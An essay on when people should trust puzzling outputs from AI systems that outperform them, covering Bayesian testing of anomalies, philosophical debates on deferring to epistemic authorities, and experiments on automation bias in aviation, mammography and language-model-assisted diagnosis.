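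The last set of numbers is the "seeds" for elliptic curves in a standard adopted in 2000. A public procedure scrambles each seed to produce a curve, so nobody can just write down a curve they like, but they can try seeds until a suitable curve appears. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could probably find one in a million tries. The NSA never explained the seeds, and people searched for years for a joke phrase that one of its employees remembered using to make them.

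On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal Claude models had taken less than half an hour to work out where the seeds came from. According to Anthropic, they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, not from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible, because someone who takes seeds from such a generator has far less freedom to pick a convenient one. Both the people who suspected a backdoor and those looking for the phrase had assumed that such strange numbers must mean something.

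### Ways to test a single anomaly

Bayes' rule gives a starting probability that a baffling output is sound, and anyone with time to investigate can improve on that estimate. A test is useful to the extent that a sound output and an error would give different results.

The easiest test is to run the system again on the same input. A move caused by a timing bug will probably not recur. If a move appears only once in thousands of runs, it is hardly typical of the system's play, so the system's track record is little evidence that the move is good. Rerunning won't expose an error the system makes consistently. KataGo, for example, would have misevaluated the same ring of stones every time.

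Letting the system search for longer catches errors caused by stopping too soon. In game two, Deep Blue abandoned the queen move after three minutes. It is a good sign if the preference for a strange move grows as the search deepens. But longer search does not always help, and on one hard problem KataGo kept switching between three losing moves however long it searched.

A second system gives stronger evidence, provided it doesn't share most of the first one's errors. Suppose a second engine agrees with 90% of the first one's sound moves and 20% of its errors. Its agreement multiplies the odds that a move is sound by 4.5, which raises the baffling move's chance of being sound from 43% to 77%. Its disagreement lowers that chance to about 9%. But if its developers trained it in much the same way and it also agrees with 80% of the errors, its agreement raises the chance only from 43% to 46%.

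It also helps to change the input slightly. Removing only asthma from a patient's record shows how much of the low rating is due to asthma, and removing details that shouldn't matter shows whether they do. Once people know what an output depends on, they can often judge whether that dependence makes sense, even without following the system's reasoning.

The most demanding test is to write down, before looking, what else should be true if the output is sound. If asthma really protected pneumonia patients, those with asthma on ordinary wards should also have died less often than other patients there. If DES's tables were better than random ones, they should resist some attack that random tables do not, and Biham and Shamir found such an attack.

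The prediction must be likely to fail if the output is an error. In Nate Silver's version of the Deep Blue story, Kasparov's team checked whether the more natural rook move would also have lost, and found that it would. But Deep Blue's position was already hopeless, so nearly any move would have lost, and the check would have had the same result whether the move was brilliant or random. Valsorda used a much stricter test when he set out to reproduce Anthropic's explanation of the elliptic-curve seeds, because a wrong account of where the numbers came from would almost certainly not have produced the published ones.

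## Replacing one's own judgment or weighing it against the system's

People often have to act before anyone has time to test a baffling output. Under premise 4, the system's verdict should then replace their own reasons (preemption). Adopting the verdict is often right when the system has a much better record than they do, but discarding their own reasons usually throws away useful information.

### The track-record argument

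Raz developed the track-record argument for political authority, and Zagzebski later adapted it to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version before arguing against it. Suppose you can identify a range of cases in which you are wrong more often than the authority. You first make up your own mind in each case, then give the authority's view some extra weight if you disagree. Your error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where the extra weight changes your mind, but stays higher in the rest. Raz concludes that you can match the authority only by always adopting its judgment.

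Zagzebski also cites experiments with coloured lights. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people asked to predict the next flash tend to guess green 75% of the time, and so are right about 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Zagzebski thinks people should defer to an expert every time, just as the rats always choose green. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

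But Raz assumed that no other relevant information was available. That is true for the rats, since nothing distinguishes one flash from the next, but rarely for a doctor who disagrees with diagnostic software, because the doctor has also learned things from meeting the patient.

Lackey argues that even if you should always adopt the authority's verdict, you don't have to discard your own reasons, because the authority's word could outweigh them every time. She also thinks that following the authority except when you know it is wrong would be more accurate than always following it. Zagzebski accepts that you may stop trusting a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that you can recognise this advice as absurd only by weighing it against what you already know about pills.

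Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a limited form of preemption against her. Laypeople can rarely tell when an expert is wrong, and they often feel certain because they know so little about the subject. If they are allowed to override an expert when they know better, they can easily end up doing so whenever they feel sure.

### What your own opinion adds

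In the earlier example, the system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the expert is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (66.5% of questions) or both are wrong (1.5%). The system is therefore right about 98% of the time when they agree and about 89% of the time when they disagree.

The expert should adopt the system's verdict in both cases, as Raz says. The odds that the system is right start at 19 to 1. Agreement from an expert who is right 70% of the time multiplies those odds by 7/3, to about 44 to 1, and disagreement divides them by 7/3, to about 8 to 1. One such opinion can't reverse the verdict, but several can. If four equally good experts disagreed with the system, and all their errors were independent, the chance that the system was right would fall to about 39%.

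One expert's opinion is still useful for deciding which answers to pay to check. Suppose a fully reliable check costs $100 and acting on a wrong answer costs $1,500. Over 100 questions, someone who always follows the system without checking can expect five errors, which cost $7,500. Checking every answer costs $10,000. Checking only the 32 answers the expert disagrees with costs $3,200 and leaves 1.5 errors on average, for a total of $5,450. An expert who had discarded their own opinion would see the same 5% risk in every answer and could not tell which ones to check.

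A defender of preemption could say that experts may adopt the system's verdict and still treat their disagreement with it as a reason to check it. That policy is sensible, but the experts' own reasons still affect what happens, so the system's verdict has not replaced them.

### Shared errors and missing evidence

All this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the expert is wrong whenever the system is, and also on another 25% of questions. Now the system is right in every disagreement, but in only about 93% of agreements. Paying to check the disagreements would waste money, and agreement should make the expert slightly less confident than the system's overall record would. Something like this could happen to a Go player who learned openings from KataGo and then feels more confident when it agrees with them.

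Preemptionists have a related worry about *double counting*, and it is their best argument. If the system has already taken your reasons into account, adding them again gives them too much weight. So if a system has used everything you know and reports an accurate probability for the case at hand, you should adopt that probability without adjusting it. But many systems report only a verdict, or a confidence level that nobody has tested. Your disagreement may then still be a sign that the case is hard.

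In the opposite situation, you have evidence the system lacked. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet and take a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off. Bocheński followed him. That was probably wise, but the instructor seems not to have known his student's reasons, and Jäger points out that such reasons can be good.

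Evidence of this kind can justify overruling a much better judge. Suppose that on 4% of questions you know something important that the system doesn't, and you are right 98% of the time while it is right only half the time. If you overrule it on exactly those questions, your accuracy rises from 95% to almost 97%. But if you also overrule it on another 10% of questions, where you wrongly think you have special knowledge and are right 70% of the time, your accuracy drops to about 94%, which is worse than if you had always deferred. So Lackey is right that a policy with exceptions can beat full deference, but Hexsel has good reason to doubt that laypeople can apply one well.

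Jäger also objects that we want more from authorities than true beliefs. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, not just to replace their answer with the right one. According to Jäger, Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's agreement plus a good reason of your own supports a belief better than the agreement alone. The 98% figure is an example of this.

### Experts who abuse trust

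In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey objects on moral as well as practical grounds to replacing one's own judgment with an expert's. Her main example is Larry Nassar, the doctor of the US women's gymnastics team, who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women while claiming to treat them. His patients had reasons to think something was wrong. Lackey argues that if they had been required to replace those reasons with the word of a medical expert, they would have had to believe that the abuse was treatment.

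Hexsel replies that a patient can reason that an abusive doctor would call the procedure standard, just as an honest one would, so the assurance alone is no evidence that she is safe. A preemptionist can allow this reasoning because it requires no medical knowledge. The reply is good, but it concedes much of what Lackey wanted, because the patient has to use her own judgment to decide whether the doctor's word counts.

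In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) concludes that Nassar was a genuine expert but not a genuine authority for his victims. To be an authority for someone, a source must be able to help them reach the truth and must reliably use that ability for them. A system's record in competitions or examinations may establish only the ability. People would also need evidence about what it tells users when its goals, or its owner's, conflict with the users' goals.

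### Lange's four conditions

Lange argues that opacity makes the standard objections to preemption stronger. Any expert may overlook something a client knows, but users of a very successful AI system may assume that it has already considered everything. People can sometimes spot a bad human authority by hesitation, contradictions or a failure to follow the accepted methods of the field. Lange thinks AI systems lack these signs and may also influence what else their users see. Finally, a doctor who gives up their own reasons for a colleague's diagnosis can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasoning, but an unexplained output gives them no reasons to replace their own.

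Some warning signs can be found. Consistency tests have found contradictions in the output of even a superhuman chess engine, but few users run such tests.

Under Lange's own proposal, users defer to a recognised AI authority by default and withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
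- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to Hexsel's limited preemption, which also lets people use evidence that they have reason to think the expert ignored. Lange's proposal leaves out ordinary disagreement. If an expert who is right 70% of the time reads the same scan differently, none of the four conditions is met, but the disagreement raises the chance that the system is wrong from 5% to 11%.

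The rule is useful only if people outside the company that built the system can tell when the conditions hold. They can often detect a domain mismatch when it has an obvious label. For example, anyone could have known that Waymo's published crash comparison left out freeways. Finer boundaries are much harder to see. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms failed on Hurricane Lee even though it was still forecasting tropical weather.

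Outsiders learn about a system's recurring errors once someone finds and publishes them. Before researchers attacked the Go program KataGo, even its developers had no list of positions in which it loses because of ring-shaped groups of stones. Not having heard of such errors is therefore weak evidence that a system has none, unless people have searched hard for them.

Disagreement between authorities is the easiest condition to observe, at least when a second system exists. Establishing that the second system is comparably reliable is harder. No human is as reliable as a superhuman system, so someone who applied this condition strictly would ignore four dissenting experts even when their combined dissent makes it more likely than not that the system is wrong.

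It is hard to tell from a verdict alone whether the system considered a particular reason, but a list of its inputs can help. A medical program that receives only an image doesn't have the patient's account of last week's fall, though it may detect traces of the injury. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking for a new assessment. But if the verdict doesn't change, the user can't tell whether the system weighed the information correctly or ignored it.

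### Reliability without reasons

Some philosophers doubt that a good record can justify a belief if nobody can say why the method works. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant who is perfectly reliable about certain subjects but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was irrational despite its reliable source, because from Norman's own point of view it was no better than a hunch.

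The user of a chess engine is in a better position than Norman because people have tested the engine. If Norman had written down 1,000 of his hunches and checked them all, he would have had good evidence for the next one without any theory of clairvoyance. BonJour's example is therefore a much stronger objection to trusting a source that just happens to be reliable than to trusting one that people have tested.

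Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a view of this kind, which they called *computational reliabilism*, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argued that people can be justified in trusting the results of computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step, if the process that produces those results is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its specification and against the world, from testing whether results survive small changes, from the history of similar methods and from expert knowledge. Lange cites a later paper by Durán and Karin Jongsma that applies the idea to medical AI.

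This is more demanding than counting successes, but some of the evidence is harder to get for neural networks. Engineers can check whether a simulation correctly solves the equations of a physical theory, but a network that learned to read scans from examples has no such equations to check it against. All theories that rely on reliability also face an old difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind a single output can be described in many ways, and how reliable it is depends on the description. "KataGo judging a position" is extremely reliable, while "KataGo judging whether a ring of stones is safe" has been very unreliable, and we can't tell from the track record which description to use.

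Alex John London argued in a 2019 paper on black-box medicine that doctors already accept treatments that work reliably even when nobody can explain why. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also used treatments because of plausible explanations, and some of these treatments turned out to be useless or harmful. London would rather test systems' accuracy carefully and use them only for the tasks tested than make explanations a general requirement.

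The comparison with drugs is a fair reply to anyone who thinks medicine always requires an explanation, but it raises the standard of evidence. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, so the equivalent for a program would compare patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors don't. Testing the program's predictions, a test the pneumonia model would have passed, doesn't measure what happens to patients when doctors act on them. An explanation can also reveal a problem before any patient is harmed, as the readable asthma rule did.

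### How people do with AI advice

If people weighed advice perfectly, a person with an AI system would do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of scores), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

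People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (effect size −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

One set of experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. People with the AI would have scored four points higher if they had accepted all its answers. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so people with the AI came close to the best possible result on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews.

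Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, users of a superhuman system may struggle to improve on its results by overruling it selectively, because they are by definition worse at the task overall than the system.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

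Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the 2024 study found that explanations had no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish causes, and that their AI agents may have misread some experiments. Results also vary greatly between studies, and many participants were not experts.

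On the whole, this evidence supports deferring to the verdict of a clearly better system, because people lose accuracy when they overrule it. It gives much less support to discarding one's own opinion, since few of these experiments let people respond to a disagreement by ordering an independent check. Using disagreements this way also depends on people keeping their skills. If always deferring gradually reduces an expert's accuracy to chance, their agreement or disagreement is no longer informative. Lange makes a similar argument for weighing, which gives experts a reason to keep practising.

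### Computer-assisted chess

Chess has the longest history of people working with machines that outplay them. Kasparov promoted matches between players with computer help from 1998. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, including grandmasters with their own engines. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the engines, which involved choosing the lines to examine and comparing the results.

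This became a popular argument that a person with a machine will always beat a machine alone, but the advantage shrank as engines improved. The two-judge calculation shows why. If an engine is right 99.9% of the time and a player 70%, with independent errors, the engine is still right in 99.8% of their disagreements. Checking a disagreement is then worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake is more than about 430 times the burden of checking.

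In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, but they still choose the openings and decide which positions to give more computing time. Even so, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

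## Automation bias: when charity towards the machine becomes a mistake

Following a much better system is usually sensible, but not when available evidence shows that it is wrong in a particular case. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite such evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A doctor makes a commission error by ordering a biopsy of plainly healthy tissue because the software marked it, and an omission error by overlooking a visible tumour because the software did not mark it.

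A person who follows a machine and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily shown automation bias. Suppose a grandmaster plays an engine's sacrifice and a stronger engine finds a flaw in it a year later. The grandmaster had no evidence of the flaw at the time, so deferring was justified. An aid that is right 95% of the time will mislead even a sensible user on about one question in 20.

Complacency also differs from automation bias. It means low vigilance, and people can become careless without any machine. It can cause omission errors, but it doesn't explain why somebody would see that an accurate gauge contradicts the aid and still follow the aid. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because it encourages people to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. For example, marks on a scan might draw a reader's eyes away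 from the unmarked areas even if the reader doesn't trust the software much.

The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, in which users give too little weight to a system's record. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described it in 2015, when they found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes often relied on a human instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better overall. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that other researchers have found too much trust in algorithms. Users with automation bias give too little weight to evidence about the case at hand.

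### A simulated cockpit

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving circle while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six and was wrong on the other six.

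Students with the aid missed 41% of the events the aid did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. General carelessness can't explain that difference. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted it.

On average, these students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore show automation bias towards a machine they underrate. The students' opinion of the aid still mattered somewhat, since those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for part of the task made more errors.

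Students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit may not behave like professionals, but pilots made a similar mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that such a warning wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

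### Following a robot through smoke

Seeing a machine fail doesn't always make people wary of it. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. With some, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in circles, while with others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

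While each volunteer sat in the room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, according to the conference paper *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*.

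Following the robot may have been reasonable, since smoke filled the way people had come in, and a robot that the building's owners had bought for emergencies might well lead them to a better exit. Follow-up trials are stronger evidence of bias, because in some the robot directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still followed its directions. Robinette had expected the robot's earlier failures to put people off, as they had in computer simulations without a realistic emergency. Failures that make people avoid a machine in a calm setting may have little effect when an alarm is ringing.

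### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical experiments have found automation bias in people doing the job they trained for. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

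| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this difference comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the table doesn't measure how much harm the wrong ones did compared with having no AI. Wrong suggestions were also unusually frequent, at 30%. But the design shows that a short run of successes should count for little. By the exact version of the rule of three, ten correct suggestions only put the error rate below about 26%. Very experienced radiologists who trusted the system after that run rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly.

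A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret a set of mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. These misses are omission errors, since the readers could often see the cancers without it.

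The Nottingham readers also rejected some of the tool's marks. On healthy scans that the tool had wrongly marked as suspicious, they gave the correct all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). In this study, the tool's missed cancers harmed readers' accuracy more than its false alarms did. Eye-tracking found that readers looked at the cancers the tool had missed slightly less often (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These changes were so small that they probably explain only part of the fall. Some readers may have seen the tumour and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it.

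### Flawed advice from language models

Language models add a risk because, unlike a gauge or a mark on a scan, they can produce arguments for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

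The physicians who received only genuine recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. If the planted errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, accuracy in the cases with flawed recommendations must have fallen by about 37 points. All the physicians had taken the training, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them from the errors.

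Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI system's track record. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to test whether participants had learned how far to trust the model.

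Participants learned whether to trust the model only if the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Trust started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than starting low and growing with success. Participants without feedback had no track record to judge the model by, because nobody had shown them which of its answers were right. The same is true of anyone who asks a model questions whose answers can't be checked.

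Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the habit of letting AI replace one's own reasoning "cognitive surrender". In one of their experiments, with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They were only slightly less likely to follow bad advice than good advice.

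Bad advice can also lead people to drop justified doubts. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", although most of the advice was wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the advice but got fewer right, and they were more confident.

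### What reduces the errors

Expertise gives people more evidence with which to contradict the software, but it doesn't protect them reliably, because they still have to use that evidence. It reduced the effect of wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and seems to have removed it in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of nine people reading brain scans. When software falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

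Warnings reduce some errors. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students with ordinary training obeyed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average, while those taught about commission and omission errors obeyed 2.59. But this training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to check a prompt than to keep watching for unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying "Verify" with each one or adding a second crew member.

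Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Skitka's results suggest that awareness will help more when a system gives a wrong prompt than when it fails to give one.

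Explanations seem to make people follow good advice more often without making them much better at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's use of advice overall, but participants overrode wrong advice slightly less often with an explanation (37.7%) than without one (40.0%).

A larger medical experiment seems more hopeful at first. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. A bare diagnosis improved accuracy by 5 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance.

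Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors find the model's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, doctors followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw the full reasoning or only the diagnosis. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%). When the team looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

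Explanations that argue against a diagnosis as well as for it may do better. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes promising results from this approach, but the experiment had only ten participants.

Feedback most clearly reduces automation bias, and payment may help too. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that when Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents per correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right, the rate at which they rejected wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%. Because people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects. They still accepted wrong advice more than half the time, and for many important decisions nobody can provide immediate feedback.

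### How results can improve while error-catching gets worse

Despite these experiments, the largest trial is evidence against keeping AI away from radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University, 2026).

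Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both cases, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The remaining cancers were found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives their rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is roughly 82 women compared with 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that AI support was not worse.

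An invented example shows how both this result and the one from Nottingham can be true. Suppose the software marks 800 of 1,000 cancers. Unaided readers find 640 of those 800 and 100 of the 200 that the software misses, for a total of 740. With the software, they find 760 of the marked cancers but only 50 of the unmarked ones, for a total of 810. The overall detection rate rises from 74% to 81%, even though readers find half as many of the cancers that the software misses.

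In general, let q be the share of cases the aid gets right, G the improvement in people's accuracy on those cases, and L the loss of accuracy on the rest. Reliance raises the average when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

In the 1999 simulator experiment, the aid raised students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events where it was right and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. Overall, students with the aid got 88.7 of the 100 events right, and those without it got 83.7. If these effects had stayed the same, an aid that was right less than about 80% of the time would have lowered students' overall accuracy.

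The same inequality explains why a good average can be fragile. If a hospital buys a new scanner that the software handles badly, q falls, and the readers' weakened ability to catch its errors matters much more. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, which included far more cancers than ordinary screening would, AI support reduced the share of cancers that readers found by 7%, but healthy women got the all-clear more often.

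The aid may even help partly because radiologists pay less attention to unmarked areas. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient when the AI marks the right areas, but poorly suited to finding a tumour it hasn't marked.

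The Swedish result is a strong reason to use AI support in similar screening programmes. It measures how well people and software perform together, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would catch the software's mistakes if those became more common.

### When charity becomes bias

A person can reasonably trust a strange output as long as evidence they could easily check might still change their mind. Their trust becomes automation bias when they would accept the output whatever that evidence showed. Whether a decision is biased therefore depends on how the person reached it, not on how it turns out.

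We can't observe what somebody would have done with different evidence, but there are four warning signs:

- No output would count as an error. If sensible moves show that an engine is good and absurd ones show that it is too deep to understand, its moves can no longer affect anyone's opinion of it. Deep Blue's buggy rook move briefly got this treatment.
- The person skips cheap checks, such as glancing at a gauge.
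- The person is equally confident in every case, including cases where the system itself is unsure or a second system disagrees.
- The question lies outside the system's record, and the person trusts the answer as though it didn't.

When a radiologist accepts the software's verdict that a mammogram is normal, her trust is reasonable if she first read the scan carefully, found nothing, and would have called the patient back had she found something. It is biased if she opened the verdict first and barely looked at the scan. This is true whether or not a cancer appears later. The hospital's records would not show which she had done.

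In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends that doctors form their own reading before opening the AI output and write a line whenever they and the software disagree. After a year, those notes show where the tool fails in that department. He also advises doctors to ask which patients and equipment the developers used, which helps reveal when a scan is unlike the cases behind the tool's track record. He warns them not to read a score of 87 as an 87% chance of cancer.

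Reading first takes little time compared with the benefit it can bring. Suppose the software misses two visible cancers in every 1,000 scans and a careful reader would find one of them. At 21 seconds a scan, roughly the average without AI in the cancer-rich reader study, 1,000 readings take less than six hours. But reading first doesn't fully protect against deferring to a wrong answer. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had all chosen an answer before conversing with the model, and the conversation still led many of them to abandon correct answers.

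Automation bias is less obvious in a Go student who uses KataGo to review games. In the interview with Lantz, Nate Morse says that the most toxic way to view Go is as an answer sheet. He finds that since AI arrived, weaker players have become far too confident that one move was right and another wrong. Some look at KataGo's answer before they have thought of a question. Morse instead starts with a theory, for instance that a certain exchange will gain half a point. If KataGo scores it as a three-point loss, he tries to work out why and refines the theory.

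The student with the answer sheet will nearly always be right about which move is better, because KataGo is so much stronger. Usually the student has no evidence against the engine's choice, so accepting it isn't automation bias in the strict sense. The main harm is to the student's learning, because they can repeat the move but can't tell when a small change in the position would make it wrong.

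Two of the warning signs still apply to the student. A move that KataGo rates a tenth of a point below its top choice is not a mistake in the way that a ten-point blunder is, and a student who marks both as wrong loses information that the engine displays. The student may also want to know which move will be easiest to follow up against another amateur, and KataGo's wins are much weaker evidence about that. A student who can see that a ring of stones is about to die, but trusts an old version of KataGo that evaluates the ring as safe, is a clear case of automation bias.

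### The cost of overriding a better judge

People who worry about automation bias may start rejecting good advice, which can be just as harmful. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which only some physicians had access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of the gap may be due to how the physicians questioned the model rather than to advice they rejected. But most of them would probably have done better on these cases by copying its answers, and the averages across hundreds of experiments on people working with AI show a similar pattern.

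This objection holds for people who override a better system on a hunch. A user who has only a feeling of unease, and no way to check the system's output, should usually defer to its track record. The criterion doesn't require such a user to override anything, since it applies only when the user can get evidence.

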